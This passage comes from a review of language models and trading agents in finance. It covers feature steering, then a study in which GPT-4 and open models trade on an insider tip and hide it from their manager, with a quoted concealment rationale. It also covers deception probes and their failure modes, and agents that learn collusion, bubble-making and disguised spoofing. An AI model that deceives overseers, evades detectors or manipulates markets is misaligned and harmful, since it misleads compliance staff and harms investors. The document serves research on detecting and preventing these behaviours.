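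Chen and colleagues also asked Gemma which topics mattered to its forecasts. For four of the fourteen quantities, its answers had no statistically significant correlation with the measured contributions. They conclude that the model's explanations are unreliable. This is a reasonable warning to anyone who audits a model by asking it for reasons, although errors in the feature names could account for some of the mismatch.

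They forecast stock returns using 2.1 million overnight Reuters alerts about 6,070 US-listed companies from 2015 to 2024. Each year, they fitted a regression to the previous four years of data to predict from the features whether a stock would rise. A simulated portfolio bought the fifth of stocks with the best forecasts and bet against the fifth with the worst, holding each position for one trading session.

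| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's final-layer numbers | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 named features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 named features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 named features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

Of the ten features with the largest coefficients, four concerned the wider economy, four concerned financial markets and two concerned corporate finance, with topics including unemployment, commodities and financial distress. Corporate finance became the largest group once the list reached about 1,000 features. Chen and colleagues suggest that economy-wide concepts apply to many companies, while each corporate concept applies to only a few. That is plausible, but with thousands of overlapping inputs, the exact order is probably as fragile as the stock-return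 network's.

The table shows that a regression can forecast well from named features, but it is weaker evidence that named features forecast better than unnamed numbers. The benchmark comes from Gemma's final layer and the features come from layer 20, so the choice of layer may explain the difference. A fairer benchmark would use the 3,584 numbers in layer 20 from which the autoencoder calculates the features. Random transformations of those numbers would be another good comparison, because random features did well in the market-timing model.

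The rows for 10 and 50 features also have a look-ahead problem. The researchers chose these features using coefficients averaged over all the training periods, including periods later than some of the forecasts. The full set doesn't have this problem. But much of its profit seems to have come from small companies, which tend to be expensive to trade, and the researchers don't mention trading costs.

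### Strengthening and weakening a concept

Chen and colleagues then steered the model by shifting its residual stream along a feature's direction. They first tried to reduce Gemma's optimistic bias. The model classified 67.6% of Reuters alerts as positive rather than negative for the company's shares, although only 48.7% of the alerts came with a positive return. They then strengthened or weakened a feature for positive sentiment.

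| Strength of push | Alerts classified as positive | Average same-day return, "positive" | Average same-day return, "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | +1.05% | −0.67% |
| 0 | 67.6% | +0.95% | −0.94% |
| +100 | 77.4% | +0.83% | −1.38% |

A portfolio that bought the "positive" stocks and bet against the "negative" ones had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 without steering and 4.51 when the model was steered to be less optimistic. Prompting the model to be less optimistic worked badly. It then classified almost nothing as positive, and the most extreme prompts in the two directions gave Sharpe ratios of 0.28 and 1.67.

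The downward push made the model more selective about good news, but it also narrowed the gap between the two groups' average returns, from 1.89 to 1.72 percentage points. The higher Sharpe ratio therefore probably reflects steadier returns. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the model's threshold for calling news positive. If steering does nothing more than that, a simpler method would be to count an alert as positive only when the model gives that answer a probability above, say, 70%. The study doesn't compare steering with this method.

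To test risk aversion, the researchers had Gemma choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. As they strengthened the caution feature, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose gradually, whereas prompts asking for "10%" or "20%" more risk aversion made it jump. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, because they chose steering strengths that would produce equal steps in probability and did not calibrate the prompts in a similar way.

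Better evidence came from a question in which risk aversion should make no difference. Two projects had the same risk, but one had a net present value of $12 million and the other $7 million. Gemma chose the better project at every steering strength. With strong enough prompts about risk aversion, however, it switched to the worse one, and its features for capital budgeting became less active. The prompts had apparently changed more than the model's caution, so firms that use prompts to control how much risk a model takes may also degrade judgements that have nothing to do with risk.

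Chen and colleagues also used steering to correct a mistake. For the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma forecast a rise in the three-month Treasury bill rate, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds, reversed the forecast and made the model mention rate cuts in its explanation. But the researchers already knew the right answer, and a feature that simply made "decrease" more likely would also have fixed the forecast. They don't report steering the model along random directions, a control that was useful in the market simulator study.

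### Grouping companies and checking a bank's models

Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to group similar companies. They ran 27,888 annual reports by US companies (1996–2020) through Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each report, they added up each feature's activation over all tokens and compressed the 131,072 totals to 4,000 numbers. They then measured how closely these numbers matched between companies, linked similar companies in a tree, and cut the longest links to form groups.

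The monthly returns of companies in the same group had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for official industry codes and 0.22 for the best of three conventional text models. Some of this advantage may come from group size, because the conventional models sorted companies into only 10 to 49 groups, and smaller groups tend to have higher correlations.

Molinari and colleagues also tested the groups in pairs trading, a bet that the prices of two related shares will move back together after drifting apart. They chose pairs from each set of groups using prices from 2002 to 2013 and simulated trades from 2014 to 2020, assuming no trading costs.

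| How companies were grouped | Average correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Features, original cutoff | 0.359 | 12.18 |
| Features, cutoff chosen from the previous five years | 0.385 | 9.69 |
| Best conventional text model | 0.219 | 10.57 |
| Detailed industry codes | 0.231 | 9.70 |
| Broad industry divisions | 0.187 | 7.58 |

With the stricter cutoff, the features still produced groups with more similar returns, but they no longer outperformed ordinary industry codes in trading. Even the broad industry divisions had a Sharpe ratio of 7.58, which suggests that much of the apparent profit came from the trading rule and the absence of trading costs. The sample also left out delisted companies, so the simulation would have missed some of the losses from pairs in which one company failed.

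The groups are less interpretable than the paper's title implies. Molinari and colleagues call a set of features important if it accounts for at least half of the total effect on similarity within a group. In the median group, this set contained 5% of all features, or about 6,500. With the stricter cutoff it contained 1%, which is still about 1,300. A portfolio manager could read the top few features to get a rough idea of what a group has in common, but couldn't use them to tell whether a new company would join it.

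Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, are more concerned with oversight. The two Barclays analysts present the study of models' internals as a way for banks to meet demands for transparency and compliance, and they list model validation, a bank's independent checking of its models, as a keyword. In one demonstration, they strengthened a "credit risk" feature in the small model Gemma-2B while it rated the tone of financial statements. The number of "very positive" statements it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. They took the feature's name from Gemma's own answer when they asked it to define the word "X" while activating the feature on that word.

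In another demonstration, they used features to flag biased language in loan applications. Three biased sentences had bias scores of 36% to 41%, while a neutral one about income and debt scored 25%. They also built a small decision tree that predicted share prices from headlines, but did not report its accuracy. These demonstrations show what a validator could try. Before relying on them, a validator would need to know how often the flags are wrong on real applications, and whether changing some other feature would have improved the ratings just as much.

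### How far to trust the features

No autoencoder rebuilds its input perfectly, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much theirs misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar autoencoders on two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, preserve about 85% of the variation in their input. The loss doesn't affect steering, which adds to the original numbers rather than the rebuilt ones. But it weakens any claim to have listed the concepts behind a forecast, because the missing part could affect that forecast. Molinari and colleagues may have lost more, since they used an autoencoder that EleutherAI had trained on an earlier version of Llama.

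An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Each type captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. Google's autoencoders for Gemma are one of the three weaker types, and Molinari and colleagues used the fourth. If real models behave similarly, autoencoders are most likely to miss the features for rare events, such as a government default or a halt in trading, which a risk manager would particularly want to monitor.

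Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
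| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to line up substantially with a real concept. The results therefore leave open whether trained features are meaningful, but they show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

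The accuracy of feature names needs particular care because language models both write the names and check them. One model writes a description of a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. Molinari and colleagues' average feature scored 62%, compared with 51% for random descriptions. The features that mattered to the most groups scored about 80%, so their names are more credible than the names of the thousands of other features.

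Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this naming score hardly changes when the test is repeated on the same autoencoder, but he could not check the score against known features because his artificial data contained no text to describe. Two other standard measures were worse, and their scores could fall as an autoencoder was trained further. Most of the measures he examined also failed to distinguish reliably between similar autoencoders.

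These faults weaken some of the financial results more than others. If pushing a model along a direction reliably makes it less optimistic, a firm can use that direction without knowing whether it is a "true" feature. The claim that corporate finance accounts for 61% of a forecast depends much more on the features being real and correctly named.

### Forecasting outcomes the model may remember

A language model may also have learned what happened after the news it is classifying. Gemma-2-9B came out in 2024, so its training text could have included later reports on nearly all the events in the Reuters sample. Given a 2019 headline about a company that later collapsed, the model might choose "negative" because it associates the company with failure. This would look like forecasting skill in a historical test, but it wouldn't help with news published after the model was trained. The problem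 resembles the accounting leak described earlier, but delaying a column of data wouldn't fix it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and rely mainly on comparisons. The steered and unsteered portfolios use the same model and the same news, so memory should help both about equally. This holds only if steering doesn't change how much the model relies on memory, which they assume but don't test. The argument is weaker when comparing named features with the final layer, because the two layers may differ in how much information they contain about remembered outcomes. Neither comparison shows that the Sharpe ratios themselves are accurate, so 4.24 or 5.22 may be far higher than an investor could have achieved.

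There is some evidence against widespread recall. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that smaller models like theirs are less likely to memorise individual companies' daily returns. Gemma's mistake about Treasury bills in 2008 is further evidence, because the fall in rates was among the best-known events of the crisis. But a model could fail to recall an interest rate and still have a vague sense of which companies did well.

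Information about later events could affect the company groups too. Llama 3.1 also came out in 2024, four years after the pairs-trading test ended, so it might group two companies because they later merged or suffered in the same crisis. BERT, one of the conventional text models in the comparison, dates from 2019 or earlier and could not have learned about the 2020 market crash. Industry codes contain no such information, and they matched the features' Sharpe ratio under the stricter cutoff.

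The cleanest test would use only news published after the model's training ended. Almost all the Reuters alerts are too old for this, but those from 2025 and 2026 would qualify. Researchers could also remove company names and dates from the older alerts and see how far the returns fall, or ask the model for the outcome without showing it the news. If it did nearly as well without the news, the named features would describe an article that contributed little to the forecast.

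## A language-model trader that hid an insider tip

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn let a language model place trades instead of only classifying news. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio, bought shares on an illegal insider tip and hid the tip from its manager. Other researchers have since used the scenario to test whether probes can detect deception from a model's internal activations.

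### The tip and the report

GPT-4 played Alpha, a trading system under pressure to perform at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. An employee, Sally, told Alpha about an unannounced merger. Company policy forbade trading on such information. If Alpha bought the shares anyway, it had to report the trade to its manager, Amy, who then asked whether it had known about the merger.

Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that no prompt directly told GPT-4 to lie. It still used the tip and then avoided mentioning it. How often it traded on the tip depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from telling it to pursue profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

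In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 70 billion weights each. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each model 100 times on every combination. A separate language model judged the results. They also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third traded and reported to the manager.

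| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those runs, gave a misleading report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those reports, kept up the deception when questioned | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Agents that traded on the tip nearly always hid that they had used it. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B reasoned privately that it had to answer the manager without revealing its use of improper information. It then told her that its algorithms had found promising "market trends and technical indicators".

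Teams deceived their managers more often mainly because they traded on the tip more often. Onyame and colleagues attribute this to coordination, but the job descriptions may also have contributed, since the first agent's role was to pass on relevant private signals as well as public ones. Instructions that emphasised compliance gave teams little protection under existential pressure, where they kept up the deception in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents.

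Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, cut the rate of sustained deception from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. Onyame and colleagues then had a small honest model guide each larger model's responses, token by token, which reduced the rates to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams. They tested none of the leading closed models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the best current systems would hide a tip.

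### Deception or role-play

Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that the prompt is effectively an instruction to play a trading bot. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may no more intend to mislead anyone than an actor playing a liar does. A detector that works on such scenes might then fail on a model that was trying to deceive its developers.

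The objection matters more for the claim that a probe has found an intention to deceive than it does for a trading firm, because a false report misleads a compliance officer whether or not the model intended it to.

Shkolnikov tested what drives the concealment in two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured how strongly each model favoured denying that it had received inside information, and varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when she didn't know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he phrased the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he phrased it negatively.

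The models' answers therefore depended on whether a denial could mislead Amy, which a fixed habit of denying wouldn't explain. The models may still have been role-playing, since a competent actor would also consider what the other character knows.

Another of his tests compared a motive for concealment with an explicit tactic. In one condition, he prompted the model to preserve its gains and warned it that naming a non-public source would reverse the trade. In the other, he also told it to credit the trade to public analysis. The added instruction raised concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Because the instruction made such a difference, an investigator would want to see the agent's full prompt before deciding where a cover story came from.

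### Building the probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues trained probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). The training material for their main probe had nothing to do with trading. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how such a probe works:

1. The researchers take simple statements of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and feed each to the model twice as its own response. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
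2. They record the model's internal numbers at each token except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached the word that makes the statement true or false.
3. They fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to predict which instruction came before the statement.

To score a new response of *T* tokens, the researchers average the weighted sum over the response:

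score = (1/*T*) Σ (*w*·*h*ₜ + *b*),

where *h*ₜ is the list of internal numbers at token *t*, and *w* and *b* come from the regression. They flag the response if its score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that only 1% of ordinary chatbot responses would exceed it.

The original study reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses at this 1% false-alarm rate, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). But Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of from each response's average score. Correcting this reduced detection on a set of role-playing dialogues from 96% to 73.2%. The detection rate for insider trading could have changed by more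 or less.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden when deception is rare. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 reports and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that detects 73% of the deceptive reports would flag 73 of them, along with about 1,000 honest ones. The real ratio of false alarms to correct detections could be worse, because honest reports about trades may resemble deceptive ones more closely than ordinary chat does.

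### Intention or subject matter

The honest and deceptive training examples contain the same statements, so the probe couldn't have learned to tell them apart just by the subject of the statements. The probe also did well at separating deceptive responses from honest ones within the trading scenario. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the original probe on datasets including insider trading.

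They also trained 2,000 probes of their own and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive. The result suggests that the subject of the training facts hardly matters, but a probe that detected only the kind of instruction the model had received would produce the same pattern.

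Some of the probe's errors fit that less flattering account. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard version, trained on the smaller model Gemma 2 9B, flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected false answers from the model while it played characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from its normal assistant role. Their copy of the 2025 probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.862. When they placed both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

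In another of their tests, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]" is false but follows it. The probe's AUROC on such pairs was 0.170, so it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive. The researchers supplied both answers, so the model may not have intended to deceive in either case. If so, a probe for intention should have given both answers similar scores. This probe was apparently responding to disobedience. A trader that hides a tip has also broken company policy, so part of its high score may come from the rule-breaking.

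*AgentDecept* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. It replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The probe detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM had taken no part in the deception. It must have picked up something in the transcripts, so a high AUROC alone is not evidence that a probe detects the deceiver's intention. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. This probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

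### How well the probes transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing dialogues and tested it on the trading scenario. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 for the report to the manager and 0.874 for the later denial. It may have done better on the denial because a denial states something false, whereas a report can mislead by leaving out the tip.

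Probes trained on the trading examples scored at least 0.936 on both, so the information was present inside the model, but the role-playing probe had learned to detect the wrong thing. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe 100 directions in the internal numbers and pick out the ones that seemed to represent honesty in general. A probe restricted to 19 of these directions raised the AUROC for the report from 0.706 to 0.881, without using any trading examples.

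Lie detection has worked less well on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief, such as deliberately failing at maths, and to deny it when asked. The 2025 probe method had scored 0.85 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) when prompts told the models to lie. On the trained liars it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that adjusting sparse-autoencoder features labelled as deception failed to stop a model from lying in a game, although such features did reveal some clear patterns in insider-trading prompts.

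*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results so far. It trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but with the private reasoning removed, the transcripts gave no sign of which was which. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The two models were trained differently, which could account for some of the separation.

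Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, not for misleading omissions or an intention to deceive. A report that describes real market trends but leaves out Sally's message might contain no such statement. For agents, they propose adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and probing the model's internal numbers at the answer. Amy's follow-up question could serve the same purpose, because the agent must either admit to the tip or deny it.

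### What a probe adds to the transcript

In the trading scenario, a probe adds little for an investigator who has the full log. The log contains Sally's message, the purchase that followed and a report that doesn't mention the message. In runs like the Llama example, it also contains the plan to hide the tip. Amy sees only the report, so she would gain much more from a probe, but the firm could give her the log instead.

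A language model can do much of this work by reading the log. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, a judge that could read the private reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured the judge, because the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Probes become more valuable when an agent's reasoning is missing or unreliable. On a benchmark of agents carrying out hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes scored an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The improvement is small, but the probes cost orders of magnitude less to run. A firm could afford to probe every report and send the highest-scoring ones, along with the log, to a person.

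### Checking a stated reason

A trading agent's order and its explanation of that order are outputs of the same model, but the model may produce them by different processes. The explanation can therefore be wrong without being a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would not catch the error. For example, Gemma's account of which topics drove its economic forecasts often did not match the measured contributions.

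Shkolnikov demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. He told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asked which it had chosen. Every run was identical up to that question, yet the answers were spread across the ten options, so the model could not have been reporting an earlier choice. The models also gave reasons for choosing whichever option had come up by chance. A trading agent that explains an order an hour later may likewise be making up a plausible reason on the spot.

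Confessions also need checking. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the behaviour.

Evidence other than the agent's own explanation can settle some of these questions. The firm can check whether the tip arrived before the order and whether the public data supported buying the shares. It can also rerun the agent without Sally's message, keeping everything else the same. If the agent bought the shares in 60 of 100 runs with the message and in 5 of 100 without it, the message would account for most of the purchases, whatever reason the agent gave.

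## Trading agents that learn to collude

GPT-4 wrote in plain English when it hid its insider trade, so an investigator with the full log could work out what had happened. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies simulated agents that exchange no messages and write down no reasons. Each agent learned only from its own profits, yet together they came to earn more than they would have by competing.

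### A market with two informed traders

In each period of the simulation, participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire. The asset pays its true value, *v*, at the end of the period. This value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. There are four kinds of participant:

- Two informed traders know *v* exactly and choose how much to buy or sell. These are the learning agents.
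- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to *v*.
- Price-sensitive investors ignore news about *v*. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1.
- A market maker sees the total order from the informed and noise traders, but not who sent what. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and the expected gap between price and value.

The main experiments include many price-sensitive investors, and the price is then almost exactly

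*p* = 1 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*)/500,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the agents' orders and *u* is the noise traders' order. An agent that orders *x* units earns (*v* − *p*)*x*.

Suppose *v* is 2 and the noise traders don't trade. Both agents want to buy, but each purchase raises the price for both of them.

| | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 166.7 each | 1.667 | 55.6 each |
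| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 each | 1.500 | 62.5 each |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 125 and 187.5 | 1.625 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

When both agents compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Both do better if they both hold back, but then each has a reason to cheat.

Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if it meets two conditions. The agents must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to make a short-term gain by deviating, at the others' expense. They measure the extent of collusion by

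Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the agents' average profit, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the profit of a perfect cartel. Competition scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1. In the example above, a profit of 60.8 would score 5.2/6.9, or about 0.75.

### The learning rule

The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *x*) for every situation *s* and every order *x* it could send. Each entry is the agent's estimate of the profit from sending that order now plus the discounted profits that will follow. A situation consists of last period's price, last period's value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible orders, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries.

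After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *x*) + α[π + ρ max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)].

Here π is the profit it has just earned, *s*′ is the situation it faces next, and the maximum is the highest entry for that situation. The weight on new experience, α, is 0.01, and the discount factor, ρ, is 0.95.

For example, suppose an entry for an aggressive order stands at 1,080. The agent sends the order and earns 70, well above its usual 54. But the price has moved sharply, and the best entry for the next situation is only 1,040. The new entry is

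0.99 × 1,080 + 0.01 × (70 + 0.95 × 1,040) = 1,079.78.

The entry falls slightly despite the good profit, because the order led to a worse situation. Over many repetitions, an agent can learn this way that aggressive trading reduces later profits, even though it has no representation of a rival.

At first, the agents choose nearly all their orders at random. The share of random choices then shrinks towards zero, and the agents increasingly choose the order with the highest entry.

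### How much they earned

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each market setting. Each simulation ran until every agent's preferred orders had stayed the same for a million periods in a row.

With very little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75. The agents earned only about 10% more than they would have under competition, and a perfect cartel would have earned only 12.5% more than under competition, so the index makes the effect look larger than it is in money. The price-sensitive investors lost about 108 per period to the two agents, roughly 10 more than they would have lost to competing agents.

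As noise trading increased, Δ first fell and then rose. With heavy noise, each agent again earned about 54 per period. The paper describes profits as above the competitive level throughout. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, more cautiously reports collusion when noise is low or high but not in between. Greater collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less informative about *v*.

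### Punishment and excessive caution

The agents earned similar profits at the two extremes, but in different ways. When there is little noise, an agent can infer from the price what the other agent did. If a rival buys 187.5 units instead of 125, the price rises by an extra 0.125, while noise typically moves it by only 0.0002. An agent can therefore base its next order on the last price, holding back after a moderate price move and trading aggressively after a large one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. An agent that cheats then profits for one period but does badly for at least the next.

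Dou and colleagues explain how agents that know nothing of this theory can arrive at such a strategy:

1. Early on, both agents trade mostly at random. Aggressive orders do well against a random rival, so their entries rise.
2. As random trading fades, the agents trade aggressively against each other. Profits shrink, and the entries for aggressive orders fall.
3. In situations that follow a moderate price move, those entries eventually fall below the entries for cautious orders. Both agents then hold back, which keeps price moves moderate and profits high.
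4. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest entry, so both agents return to it.

Calvano and colleagues had already found that algorithms setting product prices punish their rivals, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports. Punishment is harder to sustain in financial markets because a trader must infer a rival's order from a noisy price.

This inference fails when noise is heavy. In the heavy-noise experiments, the noise traders' orders typically move the price by 0.2, enough to hide the extra 0.125. They also make aggressive orders look worse than they are. A price move of 0.2 in the wrong direction costs 37.5 on an order of 187.5 units and 25 on an order of 125. That difference of 12.5 is greater than the larger order's true advantage, which is only 7.8 when the rival holds back.

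Bad luck then has a more lasting effect on learning than good luck. After a run of losses, the entry for an aggressive order drops, and the agent stops choosing that order, so it gets no new evidence to correct the entry. After a run of gains, the agent keeps choosing the order until ordinary results bring the entry back down. Longer training doesn't fully fix this, because with α fixed at 0.01, the latest 100 trials of an order carry about 63% of the weight in its entry.

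Each agent becomes too cautious, and because they share this bias, they all profit. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. Over-pruning also prevails when there are few price-sensitive investors, even if noise traders' orders are small. In such a market, informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so prices reveal little about their orders.

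### Forcing one agent to deviate

To tell the two mechanisms apart, Dou and colleagues waited until the agents had finished learning, then forced one to trade more aggressively for a single period.

| | Little noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| During the forced deviation | The deviating agent gains and the other loses | The deviating agent gains and the other loses |
| One period later | Both trade aggressively and earn less than usual | The deviating agent returns to normal and the other does not react |

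In another test with little noise, the researchers disturbed the price by adding to the noise traders' order. When the addition was 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount in all three cases, as agents following a trigger should. Neither agent had deviated, so the test also shows that the "punishment" is a reaction to the price, whoever moved it.

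The researchers then removed last period's price from the agents' tables and trained them again. With little noise, Δ fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than the reaction alone because it shows the high profits depended on the agents' ability to react to past prices.

The lack of a reaction under heavy noise rules out punishment, but it doesn't establish that over-pruning caused the high profits. Varying the discount factor ρ, the weight an agent gives to future profits, provides a further check. The threat of punishment should deter an agent only if it values future profits, while over-pruning should depend little on ρ. When Dou and colleagues raised ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, collusion increased in the market with little noise and hardly changed in the one with heavy noise.

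These agents are unusual in being opaque even though anyone can read all 46,500 entries in an agent's table. An overseer with one agent's table could see that it trades more aggressively after a large price move. But to recognise collusion, the overseer needs to know how the other agent behaves and what competing agents would earn, and the table shows neither.

### Remedies that work against each other

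A regulator who saw only the profits would not know what to change. The experiment without past prices suggests that limiting the agents' memory would be a good remedy for price-trigger collusion. But under heavy noise, the agents already make almost no use of past prices, and Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could even make over-pruning worse by distorting learning further.

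Over-pruning calls for better learning instead. An agent could keep testing aggressive orders for longer, or use a smaller α so that its estimates average over more trials. But in a market with little noise, agents that learn well are the ones that discover price-trigger strategies. Publishing less precise prices would involve a similar trade-off. It would make rivals harder to monitor, but it could also make what the agents learn less reliable.

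More competition reduced collusion in both settings. As the number of agents rose towards nine, Δ fell under heavy noise, and it fell under light noise once there were at least four. This remedy is hard to apply where only a few firms have the data and technology to compete.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents described so far learn the value of a situation only by reaching it many times. In a second study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), agents also have a planning module that predicts how today's trade will affect later situations. The simulated market includes investors who chase rising prices and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to bet against them. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

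Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. The planning agents buy together and push the price to $104. Trend-chasing investors then buy because the price has risen, which pushes it to $106. The agents sell to them before the price falls back to $102. The agents can do the same in reverse after bad news.

This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each agent would gain by selling before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the agents have little to punish a defector with. Dou reports that the agents still learned to coordinate, using more elaborate price-trigger rules. When trend-chasing was strong, their trading made prices considerably less stable.

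Goldstein considers this result more worrying than the first study's because it threatens market stability as well as competition. But it depends on how many investors chase trends and how much money arbitrageurs have. The simulations show that planning agents can discover the strategy under the right conditions, but they don't show how often those conditions occur in real markets.

### Manipulation by a single agent

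An agent can also learn to manipulate a market without a partner. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd reported an experiment with a reinforcement-learning trader whose only goal was profit, run in ABIDES, a simulator with a limit order book. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), the trader discovered spoofing by itself, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another simulator, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

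The agent could spoof because it was able to cancel orders, but a firm can't remove that ability, because market makers need it when conditions change. A firm could instead test for spoofing by checking whether the agent repeatedly places large orders on one side of the book, trades on the other side and then cancels the large orders.

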